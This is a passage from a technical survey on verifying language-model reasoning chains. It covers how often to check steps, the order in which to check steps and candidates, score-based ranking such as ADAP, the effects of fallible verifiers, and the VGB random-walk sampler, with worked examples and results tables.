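The cost changes little near the minimum. Checking twice as often or half as often as the best interval adds only about a tenth.

When errors are rare and checks don't take too much work, the best interval between checks is close to √(*w*/(1 − *r*)). If the error rate falls to a quarter of its value, the interval should double. Engineers have long used a similar rule to decide how often a computer should save its work. Their rule has an extra factor of √2 because a computer that fails loses half an interval's work on average, whereas a rejected segment must be redone in full.

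*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training a language model on 504 GPUs, shows that departing from the rule's best interval can waste little extra time. Saving took about half a minute and failures came every 56 hours on average, so the best interval was about an hour. In one phase of training, the operators saved every 81.5 minutes. Saving and lost work took up an estimated 1.82% of the time, compared with 1.72% at the best interval.

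The rule for *k* applies only if a check takes the same amount of work however many steps it covers. If a segment of *k* steps needs *k* separate queries, as in the graph model, longer intervals don't reduce the checking and they increase the work to redo, so the best interval is a single step.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, found a similar pattern with process reward models on mathematics problems. A relatively strong generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, did best when the verifier scored its work every three steps, reaching about 88% accuracy. Scoring every step reached 87.5% and used roughly four times the compute. A weaker generator, Llama-3.2-3B, mostly did best with a score at every step. On a harder set of competition problems, however, less frequent scoring tended to work better for all the generators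 when there was enough compute. Their method extends several chains at once and keeps those with the highest scores, so the formula for *k* does not apply directly.

### Tests on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested their formula on the same 16-step arithmetic chains they had used to measure the 4.9% error rate. With a check that cost as much as one step and was run every four steps, they forecast an average cost of 24.4 and measured 24.2 (95% interval 22.3 to 26.3). When they raised the cost of a check to 4 and then 16 steps, the best interval between checks rose to 8 and then 16 steps, as they had forecast. The result at the highest check cost is weak evidence for the formula, because the formula gives almost the same average cost for intervals of 8 and 16 steps (71.7 and 71.5).

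They then tested whether the theory could predict the cheapest method with at most a 10% chance of failure. The options were no checking, voting, checking every step, redoing rejected segments, and a combination of the last two. For a check price of 0.874, their rule gave a check every four steps. On 100 new chains, this was the cheapest method that met the failure limit. It failed once and cost 25.2 on average, exactly as forecast.

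Another experiment used chains of 16 mathematics problems in which later problems depended on earlier answers. GPT-6 Astra attempted 70 such chains in several ways.

| Method | Final answer right | All 16 answers right | Input tokens per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call for the whole chain | 65 of 70 | 64 of 70 | 1,311 |
| One call per problem, with the full history | 67 of 70 | 65 of 70 | 35,124 |
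| One call per problem, with only the results it needs and a check | 70 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 3,217 |

Checking each problem gave a perfect score but used about two and a half times as much input as a single call. The evidence that checking is more reliable is suggestive but not strong. If the two methods were equally good, all five differences in final answers would favour the same one by chance about one time in 16. The checked method also split the work into separate calls with short inputs, which may explain some of the improvement.

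The two tasks limit what one can conclude about harder problems. In both, the next step was always known and had one right answer, so correct steps could not lead to dead ends. In the arithmetic task, the checking program calculated the correct result for each segment, so it could have solved the whole task without the model.

The mathematics chains were also too easy for step-by-step checking to save many queries. If 64 of 70 chains are correct and the steps are independent and equally reliable, *r* is about 0.994. Certifying a 16-step chain then takes an average of 16.8 queries with whole candidates and 16.1 step by step. At the same reliability, a 1,000-step chain would take about 48,000 queries with whole candidates and 1,006 step by step.

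## Which candidates and steps should be checked first?

When a model writes a complete chain before checking starts, the verifier can check the steps in any order. It could check that the goldenrod is Nebraska's state flower before checking how old Pushkin was when he died, because the first fact doesn't depend on the second. A true chain takes *c* queries in any order, but the order affects how soon the verifier can reject a false one.

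### The order within one chain

Suppose a chain has three steps with reliabilities of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.6, the steps are true or false independently, and every query takes the same amount of work. The verifier stops at the first false step. If it checks the steps from least to most reliable, it reaches the second query with probability 0.6 and the third with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so it makes 1 + 0.6 + 0.54 = 2.14 queries per candidate on average. In the reverse order, it makes 1 + 0.99 + 0.891 = 2.88. About 53% of such candidates are true, so certifying an answer takes an average of 4.0 queries in the first order and 5.4 in the second, including those used on rejected candidates.

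When some steps cost more to check than others, the price matters too. Let two neighbouring steps, A and B, have prices *v_A* and *v_B* and failure probabilities *q_A* and *q_B*. Checking A first costs *v_A* + (1 − *q_A*)*v_B* on average, and checking B first costs *v_B* + (1 − *q_B*)*v_A*. The first amount is smaller when

*v_A*/*q_A* < *v_B*/*q_B*.

The best order is to check steps by increasing ratio of checking effort to failure probability. Swapping two neighbouring steps doesn't affect the effort spent on the others, and any order that breaks this rule contains a neighbouring pair whose swap would reduce the total effort. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of research on finding out whether a system works with as little testing as possible, traces the rule to a 1972 paper by Butterworth.

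Suppose checking the step with reliability 0.6 takes 10 units of work and checking each of the others takes 1. Dividing the work by the probability that the step is wrong gives 25 for that step, 10 for the step with reliability 0.9 and 100 for the step with reliability 0.99. The verifier should therefore start with the 0.9 step, which takes an average of 10.5 units per candidate, compared with 11.1 if it starts with the least reliable step.

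The order of checking matters most when a long chain has one weak step. Suppose 19 steps have a reliability of 0.99 and one has 0.5. Certifying an answer takes 23.5 queries on average if the weak step is checked first and 44.1 if it is checked last, while the minimum for any 20-step chain is 20.

When every step takes the same effort to check, the rule requires only a ranking of the steps from least to most reliable. A model's stated confidence may be good enough for this even when the numbers are much too high. If all the steps are equally reliable, changing the order of the checks doesn't help.

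### Candidates with no steps in common

A similar rule determines which candidate to check first. Let *C* be the average cost of checking a candidate until it fails or passes, and *P* the probability that it passes. If the candidates share no steps and all the steps are independent, the best strategy is to check the candidates in order of increasing *C*/*P*, finishing each one before starting the next. *Adaptivity Gaps for the Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation Problem* (Hellerstein, Kletenik and colleagues, 2022) credits this result to Boros and Ünlüyurt.

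A less probable candidate should sometimes be checked first because it takes fewer queries. For example, a five-step chain with *r* = 0.9 is true 59% of the time and takes 4.1 queries on average, so *C*/*P* is 6.9. A two-step chain with *r* = 0.6 is true only 36% of the time but takes 1.6 queries on average, so *C*/*P* is 4.4. Checking the two-step chain first takes 4.2 queries on average to find a true chain or reject both, compared with 4.8 for checking the five-step chain first.

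The figure 6.9 is also the average number of queries needed to certify a five-step chain at *r* = 0.9, because *C*/*P* is how many queries the whole search would take on average if every candidate were like this one.

These strategies use each answer to choose the next question. Someone who has to list all the questions in advance, for example to send them to a panel of experts, can need far more queries. Suppose one of 100 chains is true, each chain has 100 steps, and every false chain fails at its first step. Checking the first steps one by one finds the true chain after 50.5 queries on average, and checking its other 99 steps brings the total to about 150. A fixed list has to include every step of every chain, and even the best one takes 5,050 queries on average before the true chain is complete. Hellerstein and colleagues prove that when every step takes equal effort to check, the best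 fixed list can be worse by a factor on the order of √*n*, where *n* is the total number of steps in all the chains.

### When candidates share steps

The candidate chains that a model suggests for the same question usually share steps. Accepting a shared step counts towards every chain that contains it, and rejecting it eliminates them all. This makes shared steps more valuable to check, so the rule for a single chain can put the checks in the wrong order.

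Suppose there are two candidate chains of two steps each. They share one step with a reliability of 0.6, and the other step of each has a reliability of 0.5. The rule for a single chain is to check the 0.5 step first. Following it takes 2.25 queries on average to find a true chain or rule out both. Starting with the shared step takes 1.9, because 40% of the time that step is false and one query rules out both chains.

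Robot engineers have studied this problem in detail. To plan a movement, a robot can use a graph whose vertices are positions of its arm and whose edges are short movements between them. Finding a path through the graph is quick, but checking that an edge does not lead to a collision requires a lot of geometry. Dellin and Srinivasa (2016), in *A Unifying Formalism for Shortest Path Problems with Expensive Edge Evaluations*, describe a family of methods they call the lazy shortest path algorithm:

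1. Find the shortest path from start to goal, assuming that every unchecked edge is usable.
2. If all its edges have passed a check, output the path and stop.
3. Otherwise, pick an unchecked edge on the path and check it.
4. Record the result and go back to 1.

This algorithm is a form of generate-then-verify in which the graph serves as the prior and a collision corresponds to a false step. It stores the result of each check, so it never checks an edge twice, and each result can change which path it proposes next. If the graph is finite and the initial estimates of edge lengths are never too high, the algorithm always finds the shortest usable path when one exists.

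The most probable path would be more useful than the shortest for certifying an answer. The same algorithm can find it if each edge has length −ln *r*, where *r* is the edge's reliability. When steps are independent, adding these lengths is equivalent to multiplying the reliabilities, so the path with the smallest total length is the one most likely to be true. A "yes" from the verifier reduces an edge's length to zero, and a "no" removes the edge. For example, after the verifier accepts 37 as Pushkin's age at death, every chain that contains this step moves up the ranking.

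### Which edge to check

The algorithm does not specify which edge of the path to check. Dellin and Srinivasa compared seven rules for this choice, which they call edge selectors, on three types of problem. The table gives the average number of edges checked.

| What the selector checks | Random graphs | Maps with obstacles | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every edge leading out of the first unfinished point | 87.1 | 69.2 | 949.1 |
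| The first unchecked edge | 35.9 | 27.3 | 63.6 |
| The last unchecked edge | 34.8 | 27.7 | 74.9 |
| The first and the last in turn | 22.2 | 17.8 | 55.5 |
| The edge furthest from any checked edge | 44.8 | 32.6 | 68.0 |
| The edge most often on the best path in simulations | 20.7 | 15.6 | 56.9 |
| The edge most likely to lie on a path, with short paths weighted more | 20.4 | 14.1 | 48.1 |

The first row corresponds to a version of A*, a standard search algorithm, and does by far the worst because it checks many edges outside any promising path. In the random graphs, half of the roughly 250 edges were blocked, yet the best selectors needed only about 20 checks. Certifying an answer should be easier than this task because it requires only one true path, while finding the shortest path also requires ruling out every shorter one.

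Choosing the edge furthest from any checked edge tends to reject a path quickly. In one example, this selector eliminated most paths with a single check but needed to examine 16 paths, because its results rarely applied to later ones. Alternating between the two ends of each path took several checks per path but finished after 10 paths. Edges near the start and the goal lie on many paths, so the results of checking them can be reused more often.

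It also helps to start at the more difficult end. In one of the arm tasks, the arm started in a confined space, and checking from the start required 50 edge checks, compared with 96 from the goal. In another, the arm had to return to that space, and checking required 79 edge checks from the start and 31 from the goal. For a chain of facts, this suggests starting at the end where the model is less reliable.

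Choosing an edge also takes computing time. In the arm tasks, the selector that runs simulations spent an average of 57 minutes choosing edges and 9 seconds checking them, while taking the first unchecked edge solved the problem in 6 seconds. A slow selector would make sense only if each check took much longer, as it would if a human expert did the checking.

### Learning from earlier searches

Records of past checks can show which edges are likely to fail. In *Leveraging Experience in Lazy Search*, Bhardwaj, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) trained a selector on earlier planning problems in which every edge's status was known. It learned to imitate an oracle that had access to which edges were blocked and picked the blocked edge whose removal would lengthen the path most. In use, the selector doesn't have this information, so it scores each edge on a few features, such as how likely it is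 to be blocked given the checks so far and how long the detour would be without it.

They compared it with simpler selectors on 200 new problems of each type. The table shows the median number of edges checked for six of the ten types.

| Problem type | Ends in turn | Last edge first | Edge most likely to be blocked | Learned selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baffle | 311 | 244 | 211 | 205 |
| Gate | 75 | 74 | 50 | 48 |
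| Forest | 115 | 128 | 116 | 115 |
| Two walls | 138 | 199 | 177 | 177 |
| Robot arm, clutter 1 | 44 | 38 | 88 | 50 |
| Robot arm, clutter 2 | 41 | 32 | 84 | 47 |

When the obstacles followed a regular pattern, as in the first two rows, the learned selector checked about a third fewer edges than alternating between the ends. Nearly all of this gain came from knowing which edges tend to be blocked, since choosing the edge most likely to be blocked, based on the same past data, did almost as well. On the "two walls" problems, multiplying that likelihood by the length of the detour gave a median of 120, much better than the learned selector.

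In the arm problems, the obstacles were concentrated near the goal, so checking the last edge first worked best. The graphs had over 33,000 edges and the training data were limited, so the estimated probabilities were inaccurate, and choosing the edge most likely to be blocked took more than twice as many checks as starting from the goal. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that choosing the edge most likely to be blocked is optimal when edges are independent and no two paths share an edge, but these graphs do not meet those conditions.

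### Which cases have efficient solutions

Finding a true chain among the prior's candidates is a case of deciding whether two points in a network are connected, when each link works with some known probability and takes effort to test. Here the links are the prior's edges, and a link works if it is true. Testing ends with either a path of true edges or a cut, which is a set of false edges that blocks every path. A cut proves only that the prior contains no true chain.

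Ünlüyurt's review and the other sources on this problem give the following picture.

| Situation | What is known |
|---|---|
| One chain, independent steps | Ordering by price divided by failure probability is optimal |
| Several chains with no shared steps, all independent | Ordering the chains by *C*/*P* is optimal |
| One chain, steps that depend on one another | NP-hard, but an efficient method costs at most four times the optimum |
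| One chain, some checks possible only after others | Efficient if each check has at most one direct prerequisite, NP-hard in general |
| Chains that share steps | NP-hard in general |

The last case is hard even in very simple forms. *An Exact Algorithm for the Unanimous Vote Problem* (2025) notes that the problem remains NP-hard when all tests cost the same and the condition to be tested is a list of alternatives with two requirements each, which here means overlapping two-step candidates. *Non-Adaptive Evaluation of k-of-n Functions* (2025) attributes the difficulty for networks to a connection with the hard problem of calculating the probability that a working path exists. Networks made by repeatedly joining smaller ones end to end or side by side are easier to describe, but Ünlüyurt lists optimal methods only for shallow ones.

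*Cost-Optimal Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation* (Zong, Lehtonen and Rintanen, 2026) proves a stronger result for logical formulas in general. Calculating the lowest possible average cost is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the ways to make a formula true. The proof adds a test with an extremely high cost that matters only if the original formula is true. The best strategy always leaves this test until last, so we can use its average cost to work out how often the formula is true, and therefore how many solutions it has.

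Hardness results describe the worst case, and many practical networks are much easier. *Limited Query Graph Connectivity Test* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies networks in which a path would let an attacker reach an administrator's account, and each query takes up a human administrator's time. It proves that finding the lowest average number of queries is #P-hard even when all links take the same effort to query and have the same probability. Yet with up to 72 hours of computing, its exact method found optimal strategies for several large networks, including one with 18,795 links. Earlier exact methods had been tested only on networks of at most 20 links.

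The method works because an optimal strategy usually depends on only a small part of the network. It starts with one path and one cut, finds the best strategy for ruling out either, and adds another path or cut whenever that strategy would stop too soon. For a European road network with 1,417 links and a limit of 10 queries, it needed only 39 paths and 18 cuts.

For random graphs whose links all take equal effort to test and are equally likely to be present, Ünlüyurt reports that the best link to test next lies both on a shortest path and in a smallest cut between the two points. The result then brings the search closer to proving that a path exists if the link is present, or that none exists if it is absent.

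For a single question, it may be easy to compute the best next query exactly. Each step is unchecked, true or false, so ten different steps have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible states, and a computer can work backwards through all of them. With 30 steps there are about 200 trillion states, so a simple rule is more practical.

### Ranking candidates with a cheap score

A reward model, trained to predict how good a response is, can score candidates before verification with little computation, showing which look most promising. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, study how to use these scores to decide when to verify a candidate and when to discard it and generate another. In their setting, one verifier call judges a whole response.

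Let *g* be the cost of generating and scoring one candidate, *v* the cost of a verifier call, and *h* the probability that a candidate with a given score is correct. Suppose first that we know *h* for every score and how often each score occurs. Let *J* be the average cost of the whole search under the best strategy. Because candidates are independent, *J* is also the average remaining cost after we discard a candidate. Verifying a candidate costs *v* and saves the remaining *J* with probability *h*, so it is worthwhile if *hJ* > *v*, or equivalently if *h* exceeds the threshold τ = *v*/*J*.

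To find τ, note that under the best strategy the cost of generating a candidate must equal the average benefit of having it. This gives the equation in their theorem,

*v* × (average of *h* − τ, counted as zero when negative) = τ*g*.

For example, suppose a fifth of candidates pass with probability 0.5 and the rest with probability 0.05, with *g* = 1 and *v* = 10. If the threshold lies between the two probabilities, only the better candidates count, and the equation becomes 10 × 0.2 × (0.5 − τ) = τ. This gives τ = 1/3, so the optimal cost is 10/(1/3) = 30. On average, the search generates ten candidates and verifies two of them.

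Verifying every candidate would cost about 79 on average, since each candidate would cost 11 and pass with probability 0.14, so the search would take an average of 7.1 candidates. The optimal strategy generates slightly more candidates but calls the verifier far less often. If generating a candidate cost more than 18, it would be better to verify all of them, because even a candidate with a 5% chance of passing would be worth checking.

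The same reasoning applies to chains that a verifier checks step by step, though Dughmi and colleagues do not cover this case. If checking a chain takes effort *C* on average and the chain passes with probability *P*, it is worth checking when *PJ* > *C*, or equivalently *C*/*P* < *J*. The ratio *C*/*P* also gives the best order for candidates with no shared steps.

Ranking is less useful for such chains, because bad ones already fail after a few queries. Suppose half of all five-step chains have *r* = 0.9, the other half have *r* = 0.5, and generating or checking a step takes one unit of compute. If the verifier had to check all five steps of every candidate, discarding the worse half unchecked would reduce the average compute per certified chain from 32.2 to 25.4 units (21%). If checking stops at the first failure, discarding that half reduces the average only from 25.8 to 23.9 units (7%).

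### When the threshold is unknown

In practice, nobody knows in advance how scores relate to correctness on a new question. Dughmi and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm called ADAP, which uses the scores only to rank candidates. It works in rounds with growing budgets:

1. Generate a batch of new candidates, score them and add them to a pool.
2. Verify the highest-scoring candidates in the pool, up to a limit, and remove each one that fails.
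3. Stop at the first candidate that passes. If none does, start another round with a larger batch and a higher limit.

When a verifier call takes ten times the resources of generating a candidate, their formulas give a first round of 8 new candidates and at most 6 verifier calls. The next three rounds add 32, 64 and 128 candidates and allow up to 12, 24 and 48 calls. Easy questions are usually resolved in an early round, and the budget grows fast enough that the early rounds add little to the total used on a hard question. Good candidates left over from one round remain available in the next.

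ADAP's average cost is provably at most 154 times the optimal cost for someone who knows the probabilities. The main value of this result is that the factor is the same for every question and for all prices. But the guarantee is very weak in most cases. In the example above, it ensures only that the average cost is below 4,620, although verifying everything costs 79.

Verifying every candidate also has a guarantee. Any strategy must generate candidates until a correct one appears, so verifying each of them multiplies the cost by at most 1 + *v*/*g*, or 11 when *v*/*g* = 10. ADAP's guarantee is better only when a verifier call costs more than 153 times as much as generating a candidate, as it might if a human expert had to read a proof.

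The proof assumes that candidates with higher scores are at least as likely to be correct as those with lower scores. Some such assumption is necessary. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common scores, and only candidates with one particular score are correct. Someone who knows that score can wait for a candidate that has it and call the verifier once. Anyone else has to verify candidates with many different scores.

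Dughmi and colleagues measure this difficulty by *m*, the size of the largest set of scores in which any one could be the only score that marks correct answers. They prove that every strategy has cases where its cost is at least min(*m*, *v*/*g*)/4 times the optimum. Without assumptions about the scores, *m* can be arbitrarily large, so when *v*/*g* = 1,000, every strategy has cases where it costs at least 250 times the optimum. If each score marks either only correct or only incorrect answers and higher scores are never worse, *m* is 1, because only the highest score could be the only one that marks correct answers.

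### How much ranking saves in practice

They tested ADAP on competition mathematics and programming problems, with *g* = 1 and *v* = 10. For each problem, a small Qwen2.5 model from 2024 generated 512 candidates. The verifier compared the final answer with the published one in mathematics and ran hidden tests in programming. They compared ADAP with strategies that generate a fixed number of candidates and verify a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones.

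ADAP solved every problem in the comparison. The most efficient fixed pair of numbers that also solved them all used 2.9 times as many resources in mathematics and 5.5 times as many in programming. A fixed pair that used the same amount of resources as ADAP had success rates of only 74% in mathematics and 88% in programming.

These ratios make ADAP look better than a comparison with a practical alternative would. A single pair that always succeeds has to be large enough for the hardest problem. In mathematics it cost 5,330 per problem, which implies over 480 verifier calls even on easy ones. The fixed strategy also makes all its calls even if an early one finds a correct answer, whereas ADAP stops once it finds one. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the saving comes from ranking and how much from stopping early.

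The following table gives average costs for several other strategies. All of them except ADAP use information that would not be available in practice.

| Strategy | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| ADAP | 1,819 | 748 |
| One fixed pair for all problems, chosen anew for each random order of the candidates | 4,597 | 3,788 |
| Five pairs, for problems sorted by known difficulty | 1,584 | 799 |
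| Ten pairs, for problems sorted by known difficulty | 934 | 473 |
| The best pair for each problem and order | 602 | 180 |

ADAP needs about as much checking as a strategy that is given each problem's difficulty class, out of five. Knowing the difficulty more precisely would save considerably more checking, so a good predictor of difficulty could beat ADAP if it worked on new problems.

The scores were much more informative in programming than in mathematics. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect candidate for the same problem, the correct one had the higher score 86.5% of the time on average in programming, but 59.7% in mathematics, where guessing would give 50%. For about 30% of the mathematics problems, the scores did no better than chance or did worse. ADAP still solved these problems because it keeps enlarging its budget, but it verified more than half of the candidates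 it generated in mathematics (155 of 274 on average).

The experiments include only problems for which at least one of the 512 candidates was correct, which were 27 of 60 in mathematics and 83 of 329 in programming. On the others, ADAP would have used up all 512 candidates without success, and with an unlimited supply it has no rule for stopping without a correct answer. The same happens when all candidates share one false step. ADAP therefore needs an added limit on checking when a question may have no correct candidate, and the guarantee does not determine what that limit should be.

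## What if the verifier makes mistakes?

A perfect verifier accepts only true answers, no matter how many candidates fail first. If the verifier sometimes errs, each false candidate is another chance to accept a false answer, so a search that continues until something passes tends to select answers the verifier wrongly accepts.

Suppose the verifier gives a single verdict on each whole chain. It accepts every true chain, but it also accepts 5% of the false ones. At *r* = 0.9 and *c* = 20, about 122 of every 1,000 candidates are true, and all of them pass. The other 878 are false, and about 44 of them pass. An accepted chain is therefore true with probability 122/(122 + 44), or 73%. If *f* is the false acceptance rate, the general formula is

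*r^c* / (*r^c* + *f*(1 − *r^c*)).

Checking one candidate and giving up if it fails would output a false chain 4.4% of the time. Checking candidates until one passes raises this to 27%. The verifier's mistakes also make the search look more efficient than it is, because it ends after 6.0 candidates on average instead of 8.2.

Checking each step separately works better. A proposed step is true with probability 0.9, and it is false but accepted with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. An accepted step is therefore false with probability 0.005/0.905, or about 0.55%, and all 20 accepted steps are true with probability (0.9/0.905)²⁰, or about 90%. The result is the same whether the model writes whole chains or one step at a time. Separate checks help because many false chains contain several false steps, and the verifier has to miss all of them to accept the chain.

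The table shows how often an accepted chain is true at *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05.

| Chain length (*c*) | One verdict per chain | One verdict per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 20 | 73% | 90% |
| 50 | 9% | 76% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 57% |

A verdict on the whole chain is useful only if the verifier accepts far fewer false chains than there are true ones. For 99% of accepted 20-step chains to be true, the false-acceptance rate *f* would have to be below 0.14%.

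If the prior contains no true chain, a search with a 5% false acceptance rate per chain always ends in a false answer, after 20 candidates on average. With a limit of six candidates, the search would return a wrong answer on 26% of these questions, compared with 99% for a limit of 100, so the limit affects accuracy as well as the budget.

False rejections mainly increase the number of queries. If the verifier also rejects 5% of true steps, only 36% of true 20-step chains pass, and the average number of whole candidates rises from 7.4 to 20.4. With step-by-step checking, the average number of queries rises only from 22.1 to 23.3. But if the verifier always rejects a particular true step, no chain containing that step will pass, however many attempts are made.

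### Checking each step more than once

Zhao and colleagues give exact formulas for repeated checks. Let *d* be the false rejection rate, and suppose a step has to pass *t* checks that err independently. A proposal is true and passes with probability *r*(1 − *d*)^*t*, and it is false and passes with probability (1 − *r*)*f^t*. Let *s* be the sum of these two probabilities. Then an accepted step is false with probability

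*q* = (1 − *r*)*f^t* / *s*,

and accepting one step takes *t*/*s* queries on average. If the rates are the same at every step, a chain of *c* accepted steps is entirely true with probability (1 − *q*)^*c*.

For 20 steps at *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, the formulas give:

| Checks per step (*t*) | Chain true, *d* = 0 | Average queries | Chain true, *d* = 0.05 | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
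| 1 | 89.5% | 22 | 89.0% | 23 |
| 2 | 99.4% | 44 | 99.4% | 49 |
| 3 | 99.97% | 67 | 99.97% | 78 |

Each extra check multiplies the odds that an accepted step is false by *f*/(1 − *d*). Repeating the check therefore helps whenever the verifier accepts false steps less often than true ones, though one check is enough when *f* is zero. If the verifier accepts both equally often, its answers carry no information, and if it accepts false steps more often, repetition raises those odds.

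With a weak verifier, requiring every check to pass rejects many true steps. Suppose *f* and *d* are both 0.3, *r* is 0.9, and at most one accepted step in 10,000 may be false. Unanimity then requires nine checks, and a true step passes all nine only 4% of the time. The model has to propose each step about 28 times, and the verifier answers about 248 queries per step, or 83 if it stops at the first rejection. A majority vote needs 57 checks per proposal to meet the same standard, but true steps almost always pass, so each step takes only 1.1 proposals and 63 queries. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* proves that this difference grows with chain length. If every check is carried out, unanimity can make the total cost grow faster than *c* log *c*, whereas a majority vote keeps it to order *c* log *c* if the verifier is accurate enough.

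Adding independent checks lowers the error rate among accepted steps, but allowing more attempts at each step does not. If an attempt ends in rejection with probability ρ and in a false acceptance with probability *x*, the first accepted proposal is false with probability *x*/(1 − ρ), however many attempts are allowed. More attempts only reduce the chance that no proposal is accepted. The same paper shows that, in the worst case, guaranteeing an entirely true chain with probability 1 − δ requires an error rate among accepted steps below 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/*c*). For 20 steps and a 99% guarantee, this is 0.05%. In the example above, one check per step gives an error rate of 0.55%, which is too high whatever the retry limit, while two independent checks give 0.03%, which is low enough.

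### Checks that share a blind spot

Repeated checks are often not independent. Suppose that of every 100 false steps, the verifier always accepts the same four and accepts each of the others about 1% of the time at random. Its false acceptance rate is still 5%. A second check catches almost all the steps accepted at random, but the same four pass every time. However many times each step is checked, a 20-step chain at *r* = 0.9 is true at most 91.5% of the time, compared with 99.4% after two independent checks.

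Language models can easily have such blind spots, especially when they check their own answers. If a model has wrongly learned that Pushkin died at 38, it is likely to propose this step and then accept it. The relevant false acceptance rate is the verifier's rate on the mistakes this generator makes, which can be much higher than its rate on false statements in general.

Zhao and colleagues allow for dependence between checks by measuring the checking procedure as a whole. They count how many true attempts and how many false attempts pass every check. The error rate among accepted steps is the second number divided by the sum of the two, however the checks are related. This requires knowing the truth for a sample of attempts, so someone has to consult a more reliable source at least once.

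A reliable source can also be worth using on every answer if a fallible check first removes most of the bad steps. Suppose generating a step costs 1, a fallible check costs 0.1, and a perfect verdict on a segment of any length costs 20. At *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, with no false rejections, building a 20-step chain with one fallible check per step costs 24.3 on average. The chain is true 89.5% of the time, so adding a perfect verdict at the end and starting again after each rejection raises the average cost to (24.3 + 20)/0.895 = 49.5, and every chain that passes is true. Without the fallible checks, the best schedule of equally spaced perfect verdicts is one every five steps, which costs 169 on average. Zhao and colleagues give the general formula for such combinations.

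### How small errors build up

Small errors can also accumulate, even if a process verifier, which judges unfinished texts, never makes a large mistake. Rohatgi and colleagues study process verifiers that return a number, which in the simplest case estimates the probability that the model will complete the text acceptably. They want each acceptable text to appear as often as it would if the model wrote complete texts and a perfect verifier discarded the bad ones. This goal is stricter than finding one acceptable text.

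If the numbers are exact, one can achieve this by choosing each next step with probability proportional to the model's probability for it times the verifier's number for the extended text. If the numbers are slightly wrong, the results can be very different. In one example, a model writes strings of the letters a, b and c at random, and a string is acceptable if it contains no c. The verifier is exact except that its numbers are 10% too high for unfinished strings that end in the letter a. The procedure then chooses the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%.

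This bias is barely noticeable in a short string, but it affects every letter. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance between the actual and intended distributions, which is zero if they are identical and one if they do not overlap, grows in proportion to the square root of the string's length until it approaches its maximum. By a normal approximation, which their paper does not include, the distance is about 0.19 for 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. All the strings are still acceptable, but the long ones are no longer a fair sample from the intended distribution.

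In a second example, the verifier is exact but one step late. The model writes zeros and ones with equal probability, but the intended distribution has ones 73% of the time. The verifier's number doesn't yet reflect the latest digit, so it can't help choose that digit, and the procedure writes ones only half the time. One step later, the number reflects whether the digit was a good choice, but a procedure that only moves forward can't go back and change it.

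These errors do not build up if the verifier's numbers are consistent, meaning exactly right for some slightly different requirement. Ordinary regression training does not ensure this consistency.

### A random walk that erases steps

Their remedy, called VGB, makes random moves between shorter and longer texts:

1. Start with an empty text.
2. Give every possible next step a weight equal to the model's probability for that step times the verifier's number for the extended text.
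3. Give the option of erasing the last step a weight equal to the verifier's number for the current text.
4. With probability 1/2, do nothing. Otherwise, choose one of these moves at random in proportion to the weights.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds. If the text is then complete, output it, and if not, start again.

In the example with the late verifier, VGB can use the delayed information. The weights imply that when the walk moves, it erases the last digit 65% of the time if it is a zero and 41% of the time if it is a one, so zeros tend to disappear.

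The weights also keep the verifier's errors about unfinished texts from biasing the result. In the long run, the walk moves from a text to a version one step longer as often as it moves back. The frequency of each move is proportional to the model's probability of writing the longer text times the verifier's number for it. The walk can enter or leave a complete text only through the text one step shorter, so it visits each complete text in proportion to this product. For complete texts, VGB uses an exact final check instead of the verifier's estimate. The verifier's errors therefore affect how long the walk takes and how often it reaches a complete text, but not how often it visits one complete text relative to another.

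The main guarantee requires that exact final check. It also requires the verifier's number for every unfinished text to be within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth, so the verifier must give exactly zero to any text that cannot be completed acceptably. Under these conditions, a walk of about *c*²(1 + ε)⁴ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, comes as close as desired to the intended distribution whenever it ends at a complete text. It does so with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)*c*), so repeating the walk until it does takes on the order of *c*³ rounds in total. A known modification reduces this to *c*². Both totals grow far more slowly than exponentially, but for long chains they are much larger than the *c*/*r* queries that step-by-step checking needs with a perfect verifier.

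A second theorem requires the verifier to be accurate only on average over the beginnings of texts from the intended distribution, and does not need the final check. Its guarantee is much weaker. If a text is drawn from the intended distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ, VGB produces it at most 48*c*(1 + ε)²/δ times less often than it should. With *c* = 20, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, this factor is about 11,600. Good texts therefore do not disappear from the output, but someone still has to pick them out. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that some other conditions, including a small average error on the texts that the model normally writes, are not enough for any efficient method.

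Their experiments used small models and mostly measured how closely the outputs matched the intended distribution.

- On the task with the letters a, b and c, VGB with a trained verifier was closer to the intended distribution than forward-only sampling, and its advantage grew with length.
- On balanced brackets, no setting of two standard methods beat it on both accuracy and variety.
- When Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB's error in the distribution of their lengths was 69.8, compared with 92.2 for forward-only sampling (standard errors 8.0 and 6.6). The two methods were about equal on the types of object and the number of distinct test cases.
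- When the same model had to write English without the letter e, VGB's sentences were more coherent according to GPT-4o-mini. This test needed no trained verifier.

VGB usually took more computation, though it was faster on a task designed to delay the verifier's feedback. The experiments stopped the walk as soon as it reached a complete text, unlike the procedure in the theorems. They support the claim that erasing steps reduces the build-up of errors, but they provide little evidence about whether VGB is worthwhile for a large model solving long problems.

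### Learning a verifier from examples

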